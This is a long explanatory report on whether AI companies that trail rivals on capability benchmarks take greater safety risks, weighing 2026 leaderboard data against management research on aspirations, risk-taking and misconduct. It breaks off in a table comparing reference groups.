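# Do AI developers behind the frontier take greater safety risks?

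## What does it mean for an AI developer to be behind, and to take a safety risk?

AI developers are the companies that train large general-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots and "agents" that work through long computer tasks on their own. Few companies try to train a strong model because it takes specialised chips, scarce engineers and a lot of money. The frontier consists of the strongest models at a given date. It moves every few weeks, and a developer can fall behind just because a rival has released a better model.

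People often say that developers who trail cut safety corners to catch up, because testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time and a company that is already late has the least to spare. Leaders feel a similar pressure because they fear losing their lead. Axios, in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, described a dilemma for the heads of the top companies, who may fall behind if they slow down and may lose control of their systems if they press ahead. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause because China would not join one. The narrower claim about trailing developers is that being behind makes a developer less careful than the companies ahead of it, or less careful than it would otherwise be.

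### Who stood where in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, were at the front, with Google close behind. Two organisations publish the scores that most people cite. The company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs the same tests on every major model and averages the results into its Intelligence Index, which it rebuilt in October. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the October standings on Epoch's index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, added Anthropic's November release, Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record. The figure for Meta comes from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

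| Developer | Model | Intelligence Index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 174 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 169 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 169 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 166 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | – |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 | – |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | – |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | 32 | – |

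The three Chinese models in the table are open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and modify them. The leaders keep their models' parameters on their own servers.

Google's place in the usual "top three" depends on the measure. On Epoch's scale, Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind the leader in October, but on the Intelligence Index it was closer to Kimi than to Claude Opus 5.5. A finding about laggards is weak if moving Google from one group to the other changes it.

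xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how fast a ranking goes stale. In August its Grok 4.6 scored 61 on an older version of the Intelligence Index, against 63 for the leader and 23 points above its own Grok 4.3, and Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) placed the company level with OpenAI. Eleven weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google the sixth. The tests had changed in between, so the new index may account for some of that fall.

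Mistral, the French developer, has no model among the leaders on either index. It appears in comparisons partly because it is European. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade companies' safety practices, selects companies partly by capability and partly to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

### Measuring the gap

An index score is an average over tests, so it depends heavily on which tests are chosen. The October rebuild of the Intelligence Index replaced several tests and gave 60 percent of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. This is probably partly because public test questions leak into training data and inflate the scores of models trained on them. The new tests also cover different work, which may account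 for some of the change. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a larger gap on private tests, where open models trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones.

Average scores also hide how much a model's performance varies between tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind overall, had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the nine tests in the index. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's older Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The same model can also get quite different scores on the same index depending on its effort setting, which controls how long it computes on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, only just above DeepSeek's model at maximum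 effort.

A small gap between models may not show that a developer is behind. Epoch now attaches probabilities to its comparisons, and Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72 percent, which is weak evidence that Anthropic was behind in October. They put the chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99 percent.

The other common measure is time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's parameters became public. The scores come from another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which makes models from different years comparable. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's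 Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its parameters came out on 4 November. It grew to 93 days although neither model had changed, because the lag increases by one day each day until the next release. An average over many months is therefore a better guide than the figure for any one day. Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 index points, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software and has a reason to want a small number, but its figure is slightly larger than Epoch's.

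The lag also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity, which matters more to safety than most skills do. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the paper's measure, scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April, while the leading models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

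Trend lines deserve particular suspicion. Dborin's *Prediction* extended one on the Intelligence Index and forecast that the open-weight gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but on Raschka's measure the gap that day was still 93 days. Trend lines can mislead partly because the gap seems to vanish once every strong model scores near the top of a test. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, deals with this by setting the best result of each era to 100 and scoring other models of that era against it. On that scale, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o, with 94.1 against 95.5.

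These measures cover only models that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Axios reported that within a week of releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed that a stronger unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. If leaders hold back more than followers do, the real gap is wider than the published one, and nobody outside the companies can check.

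Measuring lag by public release date can also make careful developers look further behind. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, so counting from public release makes Google look almost two weeks slower. Similarly, a developer that spent two extra months on safety testing would look two months further behind. A study that ignores this effect could miss real corner-cutting among companies that are behind for other reasons.

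### Three ways to be behind

So far, "behind" has meant weaker than rivals. A company can also be behind its own goals or short of money, and any of these can happen without the others.

Meta trails on benchmark scores. Muse Wonder's 44 points put it 14 below Claude Opus 5.5, and although Meta also has a version called Wonder Full, no Meta model scored above Gemini 4 Argon's 50 in October. Yet when Meta unveiled the models on 12 October, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Muse Wonder "brings us to the frontier", in a post quoted by The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Executives usually praise the products they launch, so the remark is weak evidence of what Meta's managers believe in private. Meta was also in a very different position from a start-up with the same score and six months of cash left, because its advertising business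 pays for its AI work.

The difference matters because managers act on what they perceive. Researchers who study firms use the term "aspiration level" for the performance that managers treat as the line between success and failure. Managers may base it on rivals' results or on their own past results. In October, Google was below its strongest rivals but well above its own recent result, the 157 that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored on Epoch's scale in early September. It is unclear whether Google's managers felt behind that month. An index can show that a developer is weaker than its rivals, but other evidence is needed to show that its managers are disappointed or that it is short of money.

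### Care and danger

"Taking a safety risk" is ambiguous too. It can describe how a developer behaves or how much harm may follow.

Safety conduct is how thoroughly a developer tests a model before release, what safeguards it builds, what it discloses, and whether it will delay a launch when a test goes badly. Cutting corners means skipping or shortening some of that work to save time or money. The phrase implies a change or a choice. A company that never built a safety team has poor safety conduct, but that may have nothing to do with its rank among developers.

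Hazard is the harm that a developer's models could cause. It depends on the developer's care, what the models can do, and how many people can use them. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 grades, which run from 0 to 4.3, Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 and Mistral lowest with 0.33. The grades rely on public documents and a questionnaire that Mistral did not return, so its low grade partly reflects how little it disclosed. But even if Mistral is the less careful of the two, Anthropic built the more dangerous model. Its model Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks for them without human help, some for under $50 a run. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for unrestricted release. Criminals can't get such flaws from a model that is unable to find them, however little its developer has tested it.

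Neither a developer's rank on an index nor its safety grade is enough to show how much danger it creates, because a weaker model that is openly available may do more harm than a stronger one with restricted access. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that trails by half a year in cybersecurity, the published security fixes for the Firefox browser and had it develop attacks on users who had not yet received them. Bogaart and colleagues report that it broke six recent versions for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and Z.ai cannot recall the copies.

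### Two claims to test

The suspicion about laggards contains two separate predictions, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

The **between-firms** version of the claim is that, at any given date, trailing developers take less care than leaders. We can test this by ranking developers by capability and by conduct, then comparing the two rankings. It would count against the claim if trailing developers tested, disclosed and delayed as much as leaders, or if the difference disappeared among companies of similar size, in the same country, with the same policy on releasing weights. Comparing similar companies is necessary because a small company may have both a weak model and a small safety team because it has few people. A correlation between the rankings would then be real, but it wouldn't show that falling behind caused developers to take less care.

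Within a firm, the claim predicts that a developer's care falls when it drops back and recovers when it catches up. Comparing a company with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as nationality or founding culture. It would count against the claim if xAI took no more care in August, when Grok 4.6 had just reached the frontier, than when Grok 4.3 was 23 points lower. It would also count against the claim if a company loosened its safeguards while it was in the lead. If leaders and laggards all loosened their safeguards in the same months, competition in general or a change in the law would be a better explanation than being behind. If a company's care fell when it dropped back but stayed low after it caught up, only half of the prediction would hold.

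Meta is a useful test of whether managers respond to their distance from rivals or to their own goals. After October, Meta still had a reason to hurry if that distance is what drives them, but much less reason if they respond to their own goals and Zuckerberg meant what he wrote.

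## Why might falling short of a goal make a firm take more risk, or less?

Whether Meta's managers felt any need to hurry after October depends on what they count as failure. Most research on how managers judge failure starts from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by the economist Richard Cyert and the organisation theorist James March. Cyert and March thought that managers have too little time and information to always look for the most profitable course, as economists usually assumed firms did. In their account, managers set a target, or "aspiration level", leave things alone while results meet it, and look for something to change when results fall short.

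Cyert and March called this search for a remedy "problemistic search" and, as Xu, Zhou and Du (2019) summarise in *Deviant versus Aspirational Risk Taking*, saw it as motivated, simple-minded and biased. It is motivated because a particular problem starts it and solving the problem ends it. It is simple-minded because managers look first near the symptom and near what the firm already does. It is biased by people's training and hopes. Engineers, for example, tend to find an engineering fault, and salespeople a pricing one.

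Suppose an AI developer's next model is running late. Safety testing comes shortly before launch, so it is close to the problem, and managers can shorten it this week, whereas a better training method might take a year. Short-sighted search is therefore a reason to expect developers to cut corners on safety, although managers have other quick remedies, such as cutting prices. They may also consider more distant options if the quick remedies fail. *An experimental study of micro level heterogeneity in problemistic search* describes a firm's search as a mix of nearby and distant options that shifts towards the distant ones after bad results.

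Xu and colleagues use the same point about speed to distinguish two kinds of risk. "Deviant" risks are illegal or unethical acts such as bribery, which can bring in business at once. "Aspirational" risks, such as research and development, take years to produce returns and need steady funding. They argue that a failing firm will tend towards deviant risks, though they concede that some ambitious firms respond to a setback with more research. Skipping a safety test may be legal, but like bribery it benefits the firm immediately, while any harm to the firm would come later.

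### How the aspiration level moves

Aspirations adapt to experience. In Cyert and March's formula, the new aspiration is a weighted average of the old aspiration, the firm's latest performance and the latest performance of comparable firms. A simpler version leaves the other firms out:

new aspiration = *w* × old aspiration + (1 − *w*) × latest performance

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and a high value means that managers are slow to change their goal. Suppose a developer's managers start with a goal of 50 on some index and give both terms equal weight, so *w* is 0.5. The developer scores 40, 44 and 48 in three successive periods, while its rivals improve faster.

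| Period | Score | Aspiration from own past | Gap | Rivals' average | Gap to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | −10 | 50 | −10 |
| 2 | 44 | 45 | −1 | 56 | −12 |
| 3 | 48 | 44.5 | +3.5 | 62 | −14 |

The aspiration is 45 in period 2 (half of 50 plus half of 40) and 44.5 in period 3 (half of 45 plus half of 44). By period 3 the managers are succeeding by their own standard, although they have fallen further behind their rivals in every period. If they judge themselves by their own past, any pressure to cut corners should fade long before they catch up. It would fade even sooner with a *w* of 0.2, which the organisation researcher Henrich Greve estimated from company data, because the aspiration would drop to 42 in period 2 and that period's score of 44 would already beat it.

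Evidence from a real company gives the rule some support. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* (Mezias, Chen and Murphy, 2002) found that the old target and the latest shortfall both affected the new target, as earlier laboratory work had suggested.

The part of Cyert and March's formula that blends a firm's own past with its rivals' results has done less well. Bromiley and Harris (2014), in *A comparison of alternative measures of organizational aspirations*, tested three versions of the theory on data about research spending, misstated accounts and the uncertainty of future earnings. The blended version fit best in only 1 of 18 comparisons. A version in which managers react separately to their firm's past and to its rivals' results fit best in 9, and a version in which managers switch between the two fit best in the other 8. In the switching version,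 managers of firms below the industry average aim for the average, and those above it aim to beat their own last result by 5 percent. Under this version, managers at the developer in the table would be dissatisfied throughout, because they would look only at their rivals.

Bromiley and Harris also compared six measures of performance. Net income, which is not adjusted for a firm's size and which accountants can manipulate, predicted behaviour best in 10 of 18 cases. They attribute this to managers responding to the number that the press, stock analysts and bonus plans use. For the same reason, a much-quoted AI index could affect managers' decisions even if it measures capability badly.

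### Why a loss can invite a gamble

Cyert and March explained why managers start looking for a change, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave a reason to expect that change to be risky. In their prospect theory (1979), people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. People also give losses about twice as much weight as gains of the same size.

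In an invented example, a manager values a gain of *x* points at √*x* and a loss of *x* points at −2√*x*. If the developer completes its safety tests, it will certainly finish 10 points behind its rivals. If it releases early, it has an even chance of drawing level or of finishing 20 points behind because the launch goes wrong. The average result is the same, but the manager values the certain loss at −6.3 and the gamble at −4.5, and so gambles. With gains instead of losses, the preference reverses, because a certain lead of 10 points is worth 3.2 and an even chance of 20 points or nothing is worth 2.2. The manager gambles when facing a loss because the second 10 points of loss hurt less than the first 10. The double weight on losses doesn't affect either choice.

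Most people choose roughly like this in laboratories. Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler report in *Unfinished business* (2023) that between 58 and 92 percent of subjects did so in Kahneman and Tversky's original experiments. But subjects in such experiments choose between two options with stated odds, whereas managers have to find their options first and seldom know the odds. March and the decision researcher Zur Shapira reviewed studies of executives in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987) and concluded that executives pay little attention to probability estimates and distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. A manager who would refuse to bet on a coin toss might therefore release a half-tested model without thinking of it as a bet.

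### Why a threat can make managers cautious

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) made the opposite prediction in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. They argued that people, groups and organisations react to a serious threat in much the same way. They take in less information, fewer people make the decisions, and everyone falls back on what they know best. A disappointing quarter is not enough to count as a threat, because people must foresee harm to their vital interests, as Amabile and Conti (1999) restate the definition in *Downsizing changes in the work environment for creativity*.

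Staw and colleagues based the argument on earlier studies, including experiments on individuals under stress, and collected no new data on firms. Researchers still haven't settled when the effect occurs. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the later literature and asked researchers to clarify which threats produce rigid responses and in what circumstances.

Anxious managers may also want to avoid making things worse. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, distinguish this motive from rigidity, which keeps managers from thinking of the risky option at all. Managers who want security think of it but reject it. Their choices may be erratic, because their wish for security competes with their wish to improve.

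Threat rigidity predicts that a frightened management will change less, which helps safety only if the firm's old routine was careful. An AI developer that usually tests thoroughly will probably keep doing so, but one that usually releases a model as soon as the scores look good will keep doing that too. A safety team may also find it harder to be heard when a few executives make every decision and take in less information.

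### Why success can also lead to risk

Firms that are doing well also have a reason to take risks. They build up slack, meaning money and staff beyond what they need to keep operating, which lets them run experiments that might fail. Researchers call this slack search. If slack search and problemistic search both occur, risk taking should be highest among the worst and best performers and lowest among those in the middle.

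Xu and colleagues object that this combination mixes two kinds of explanation, because problemistic search is about a firm's motive for taking risks and slack search is about its capacity to take them. Spare money allows a firm to take a risk but gives it no reason to, since managers could as easily pay a dividend or buy bonds. Unsuccessful firms can have slack too. Xu and colleagues point to Chinese state-owned companies that the government keeps funding through repeated failure. An AI developer can likewise trail the frontier and have plenty of money, as Meta does.

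A leading developer with slack, or money to spare, can build a larger and more dangerous model and also pay for a larger safety team. It could then be taking a bigger risk without being any less careful.

### Which line the managers are watching

March and Shapira offered a way to reconcile these predictions, first in their work on executives and then in a formal model in 1992. They suggested that managers focus on either the aspiration level or the survival point, which is the level of performance below which the firm fails. Managers who focus on the aspiration level take more risk as performance falls further below it, because they want to close the gap. Managers who focus on the survival point take less risk, because they see the same shortfall as a step towards failure.

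The model must specify whether managers focus on the goal or the survival point. Audia and Greve proposed that they focus on whichever is closer to the firm's current performance. A firm with large reserves has a lower survival point because it can withstand results that would put a small firm out of business. Audia and Greve used this rule to predict how Japanese shipbuilders of different sizes would react to poor results.

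Suppose two AI developers are equally far behind. Managers at each rate its overall performance, including sales, at 45 out of 100 and aspire to 60. One has a rich parent company that will keep funding it unless performance falls below 15. The other has nine months of cash, and its investors won't put in more if performance falls below 40.

Both developers are 15 points below their aspiration. The one with the rich parent is 30 points above failure, so its managers focus on the aspiration. The one that is short of cash is only 5 points above failure, so its managers focus on survival. Either could release its next AI model before finishing the tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose an early release has an 80 percent chance of raising performance from 45 to 55 and a 20 percent chance of causing a scandal that lowers it to 35. The developer with the rich parent would survive either result.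 The one that is short of cash would fail at 35, so an early release has a 20 percent chance of closing it. In the theoretical model, the developer with the rich parent therefore releases early, and the one that is short of cash finishes its tests.

Bad news widens the difference. If both slip to 42, the developer with the rich parent has a larger gap to close and more reason to gamble, while the other is 2 points from failure and has more reason to be careful.

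The prediction about the poorer developer depends on what its managers think might destroy the company. The example assumed that they fear a scandal. But if full testing takes four of their nine months, and investors want to see a finished product, they may fear the delay more. Releasing early then protects the company, even though it is worse for everyone else. Evidence from other young firms suggests that this could happen. In *Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival*, Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie (2016) found that founders of Swedish firms under threat tended to try to grow their way out rather than close. Growth is a different decision from safety testing, but managers who had frozen or turned cautious wouldn't be expected to pursue it.

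A rich parent company may also own other businesses that a scandal would damage, and so have more to lose than its AI unit does. In all of these theories, risk means uncertain results for the firm. But an AI accident may mostly hurt outsiders, and if managers expect the firm to bear little of that harm, they could skip tests even while trying to avoid any risk to the firm.

### Behind whom?

A firm can trail the leader and still beat its nearest peers. Moonshot, for example, trailed Anthropic on the Intelligence Index in late 2026 but was 14 points ahead of its Chinese rivals DeepSeek and Z.ai. Its managers had reason to feel disappointed or pleased, depending on whether they compared themselves with Anthropic or DeepSeek.

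*Self-Assessment versus Self-Improvement Motives*, by Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler, distinguishes comparison with similar firms, which shows managers how they are doing, from comparison with industry leaders, which gives them something to strive for. Managers who feel threatened may instead pick weaker firms to protect their self-image. Blettner and colleagues expected managers to react more strongly to falling behind similar firms than to falling behind leaders. Almost every firm is behind the leaders, so being behind them is less alarming, and a firm that is very far behind may stop treating them as a standard. Their analysis of 99 studies found that the choice of comparison group changes how firms respond, but the difference was clearer among firms ahead of the group than among those behind it.

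If that reasoning is right, a developer's distance from the frontier could be a poor measure of the pressure it faces. A developer a few points behind a close rival might face more pressure than one a year behind the leader.

A firm can also fall short of investors' expectations. In a study of firms' research spending, Gentry and Shen (2012) argue that managers treat stock analysts' forecasts differently from aspirations. Managers choose comparable peers to judge themselves accurately, but they try to meet forecasts because their pay and jobs depend on it. An AI company that leads its rivals could therefore still be under pressure because it promised investors more.

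*Learning from Inconsistent Performance Feedback* describes how decision makers frequently treat mixed results as success and carry on as before when a firm does well by one comparison and poorly by another. A developer that trails the frontier but has beaten its own last model has mixed results of this kind, so it may change nothing, including its safety work.

The form of the target matters as well as the choice of rivals. In *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues (2025) modelled people who try something new whenever they miss their target. Each option has a payoff between 0 and 1, which has some chance of changing in every period. When that chance rises from 4 to 25 percent, the fixed target with the best long-run results becomes less ambitious, falling from 0.83 to 0.67. The best rank target becomes more ambitious, rising from beating 17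 percent of one's peers to beating 33 percent. The model is about performance inside a firm and does not include safety. Rank targets also differ from fixed ones in a way that matters in a race, because all developers can reach a fixed level of capability but only one can be first. If they all aim for first place, nearly all of them will always fall short, however good their models are.

### When the theory can explain anything

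With so many possible reference points, it is easy to explain any result afterwards, so nothing a developer does would count against a theory used this way. If a trailing developer skips its tests, we can say its managers were focused on the aspiration level, and if it tests thoroughly, we can say they were focused on the survival point. Similarly, we can say that a leader skipped tests because it had slack, or ran them because it had no gap to close.

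The choice of weights in the updating rule can also change whether a developer counts as falling short. In the three-period example, the developer beat its aspiration by 3.5 points in the last period. Under Cyert and March's full formula, with half the weight on the old aspiration, a quarter on the developer's own latest score and a quarter on its rivals' latest average, the aspiration becomes 47.5 in period 2 and 48.75 in period 3, so the same score of 48 counts as a failure.

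The term "aspiration level" has competing definitions. Those listed by Greve (2009) in *Model* include the performance a person sets out to reach and a neutral point that is neither pleasing nor disappointing. For example, Meta's managers may have set out to build the best model in the world without regarding fourth place as a failure. Researchers have also added managers' experience, pay, narcissism and overconfidence to the theory. Any of these may matter, but each also gives researchers another way to explain away a failed prediction.

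Bromiley and Harris point out that managers can make a result look like success or failure by choosing the comparison. A researcher who picks the reference point after seeing the outcome can do the same, perhaps without noticing. To avoid this, the researcher would write down, before looking at how a developer tests its models, which rivals its managers compare themselves with, how long its money will last, and whether a scandal or a delay is more likely to ruin it. The theory would then be in doubt if a developer with a rich parent fell behind the rivals it had named and tested as carefully as before, or if a developer that was short of cash and had most to fear from a scandal started skipping tests. Outsiders can often learn who owns a developer and which rivals it names at a launch, but few private companies publish how long their cash will last.

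## What have studies of underperforming firms found?

In 2006, Audia and Greve searched for tests of these theories and found only six earlier studies in which falling short had a clear effect on how much risk firms took. In four of them, firms took more risk as their results got worse. In the other two they took less, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The literature has grown a great deal since then, and *Unfinished business* pools 205 studies. These mostly cover decisions such as investment, research spending and changes of strategy, so they show how managers of underperforming firms treat risk in general but provide little evidence about safety.

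### Who retreats and who expands

Audia and Greve tested their rule that managers focus on either the goal or the point of failure, whichever is closer, using 178 yearly observations of 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. They measured risk by factory expansion, tracking the value of each firm's machinery and a broader index that added its other fixed assets and its workforce. Expanding a shipyard is risky because demand for ships swings widely and the machinery is hard to move or put to other uses. The firms also guaranteed their workers jobs for life, so they could not easily shrink again.

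Across all firms, when return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' money) fell below a firm's own past level, the firm expanded less on the broad index, but there was no clear effect on machinery. This was because small and large firms changed their machinery in opposite directions. By the study's estimates, a return on equity 10 points further below the firm's own past level went with about 7 percent less machinery at Naikai, the smallest firm (538 employees), and about 31 percent more at Mitsubishi, the largest (78,104 employees). The Mitsubishi figure lies at the far end of a line fitted through 11 firms, so its direction is more believable than its size. On the broad index, large firms also expanded more when return on equity fell, but they showed no reliable reaction to a fall in return on assets (profit as a share of everything the firm owns).

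Audia and Greve adjusted for cash flow, so a shortage of cash alone doesn't explain what the small firms did. A failed expansion was also riskier for small firms, because their debts and interest burden rose significantly when they expanded, which did not happen at large firms.

These results fit the prediction that poor developers become cautious and rich ones gamble. But small shipbuilders that retreated also saved money by not expanding, and an AI developer can save money by skipping safety tests. To cut spending, a frightened AI developer that behaved like Naikai might put off training a larger model, which would reduce the danger it creates, but it might also shorten its safety testing.

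### Misconduct

Xu and colleagues looked for signs of bribery, a risk that is cheap, quick and illegal, among 2,224 listed Chinese companies from 2007 to 2013 (9,633 firm-years). Companies don't report bribes, but Chinese companies did publish their entertainment and travel spending, where managers use fake or inflated receipts to hide bribes. Xu and colleagues estimated what each company would normally spend, given its sales, assets, marketing budget, capital intensity and executive pay, and treated the unexplained remainder as suspected bribery. They stopped at 2013 because an anti-corruption campaign then led companies to hide the spending. One large railway builder reported 800 million yuan of such spending in 2013 and none in 2014.

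Suspected bribery was higher the further a company's return on assets fell below its industry's average. The table compares suspected bribery at a company with a large shortfall (about 8 percentage points) and at one with a very large shortfall (about 14 points).

| Group of companies | Difference in suspected bribery |
|---|---|
| All | 24.8% |
| In provinces with weak legal institutions | 45.5% |
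| In provinces with strong legal institutions | no reliable difference |
| In highly competitive industries | 26.0% |
| In less competitive industries | no reliable difference |

By contrast, a shortfall had no reliable effect on spending on research and development, the study's example of an ambitious and legitimate risk. Above the industry average, companies spent more on research the better they did, while suspected bribery did not change reliably.

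The percentages make the link look stronger than it is. The unexplained spending averages close to zero, so a modest difference becomes a large percentage. The simple correlation between a company's shortfall and its suspected bribery was only −0.03, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect one. The extra spending could also be innocent, because a company losing customers has good reason to take more of them to dinner. Xu and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate bribes from ordinary relationship-building. The difference between provinces suggests bribery, though, because spending on honest dinners with clients shouldn't depend much on the local courts.

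The effect was stronger in smaller companies, in companies not owned by the state, and under chief executives who were young or new to the job. In Japan, small firms were the ones that retreated. The two studies cover different countries and decades, but together they suggest that a small firm in trouble may avoid expensive public gambles and still be tempted by cheap, hidden ones. That combination would be worrying in an AI developer, because the company would look cautious to outsiders.

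Accounting fraud seems to follow the same pattern as bribery. Harris and Bromiley (2007), in *Incentives to Cheat*, linked financial misrepresentation to firms performing below their aspirations. But Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010) found illegality among firms that were doing well. Blettner and colleagues cite that work in arguing that successful firms take large risks to protect their results and the resulting prestige.

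Xu and colleagues saw no such rise among their high performers and concluded that misconduct is probably less common among successful companies than earlier work implied. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers detect misconduct. Records of illegality contain only detected cases, and Xu and colleagues note that the public watches reputable companies more closely. They inferred misconduct from accounts, so their measure doesn't depend on anyone being caught. But it covers only one offence in one country, and successful firms elsewhere may still break other rules. Evidence of misconduct at a leading AI developer would therefore not be an anomaly that the theory has to explain.

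### How large is the average effect?

*Unfinished business* reports an average correlation of −0.076 between performance below the aspiration level and a firm's response, meaning that firms respond more the further their performance falls below that level. The correlation accounts for about 0.6 percent of the variation in firms' responses (the square of −0.076). Blettner and colleagues, who counted only comparisons with other firms, found a similar average of −0.084.

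The spread around that average matters more. Blettner and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between −0.338 and 0.171 in 95 percent of settings. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly one setting in four has the opposite sign, meaning that firms respond less the further behind they fall. About 99 percent of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies, such as the industry or the kind of response they measured, rather than chance. Pooling firms that react in opposite ways, like Naikai and Mitsubishi, would also produce a weak average, because their reactions partly cancel out.

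Other reviews also found mixed results. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler, 2021) reviewed 113 studies, whose results often varied and sometimes conflicted. Kotiloglu and colleagues think researchers can largely reconcile the conflicts by separating different kinds of feedback, action and circumstance. *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2018) pooled 259 results from 154 studies and found better evidence that firms search for a remedy than that they change what they do. A later version with 156 studies, *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2019), reported average effects from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on the type of target, response and firm.

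Firms can search for solutions without changing what they do, which matters for safety. A developer that falls behind may commission reviews of why its releases are slow, and even consider shorter testing, without shortening anything.

Blettner and colleagues calculated both averages from simple correlations, which don't adjust for a firm's size, age or country. Underperforming firms may differ from others in ways that affect their risk taking, so the averages don't show that the shortfall caused the response.

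### Behind rivals, or behind the firm's own past?

The claim that trailing AI developers take greater safety risks concerns their distance from rivals, and the shipbuilding study does not support it. Audia and Greve repeated every test with the other shipbuilders' average as the standard and found no significant effect on machinery or overall expansion, whether or not they accounted for firm size. The reactions described above were all to performance compared with the firm's own past. If managers at AI developers react the same way, distance from the frontier will matter little to them.

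There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, with 11 firms, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Second, Audia and Greve suspect that managers ignored their rivals because shipyards differ so much in what they can build that each firm looks like a special case. Greve had earlier found strong reactions to rivals among radio stations, which are more alike. AI developers are closer to radio stations in this respect, because they sell similar products and outsiders rank them on the same tests.

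Xu and colleagues found more suspected bribery at companies in China whose return on assets was below their industry's average, and at those whose return was below their own previous year's. The estimated effect of being one point below the industry average was nearly twice that of being one point below the previous year.

Comparisons inside a company may matter more than either of these. *Disentangling Risk and Change* (Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno, 2015) used data on 3,225 American mutual funds from 1980 to 2006 to compare each fund with similar funds, both in the same investment company and elsewhere. Using mutual funds made it possible to separate risk from change, which most studies mix together. Risk was how widely a fund's returns swung, and change was how much the manager traded, altered the concentration of the holdings or adjusted the fees.

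Kacperczyk and colleagues found that fund managers took more risk when they trailed other managers at their own company, but made more changes without taking more risk when they trailed funds at other companies. Trailing funds at other companies also seemed to raise a fund's total risk at first, but that effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for the comparison within the company.

Kacperczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to managers' fear of losing their jobs. Trailing the market is a problem for the company, but managers who trail their colleagues may lose a bonus or be fired. One manager told the researchers, "If you are at the bottom, then you better prepare to move." Trailing colleagues was also more strongly linked to risk-taking in recessions, when a fired manager would struggle to find another job. Managers made the riskiest changes, such as moving into small companies'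 shares, when they were behind their colleagues but ahead of the outside market, a combination the researchers had not predicted.

By analogy, a research leader whose team is losing to another team in the same company could be more tempted to skip a test than a chief executive whose company is losing to a rival. Rankings of companies would not show that pressure. The analogy is loose, because a fund manager can raise a fund's risk in an afternoon by buying different shares, while many people have a say in releasing an AI model. But it is close in one way, since fund managers take risks mainly with other people's money, and much of the harm from an unsafe model would also fall on other people.

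The most direct evidence on trailing the frontier comes from Blettner and colleagues, who sorted their results by the group each study used as the standard.

| Firm falls below | Number of results | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Its industry's average | 53 | −0.087 |
| Similar firms, such as direct rivals | 20 | −0.098 |
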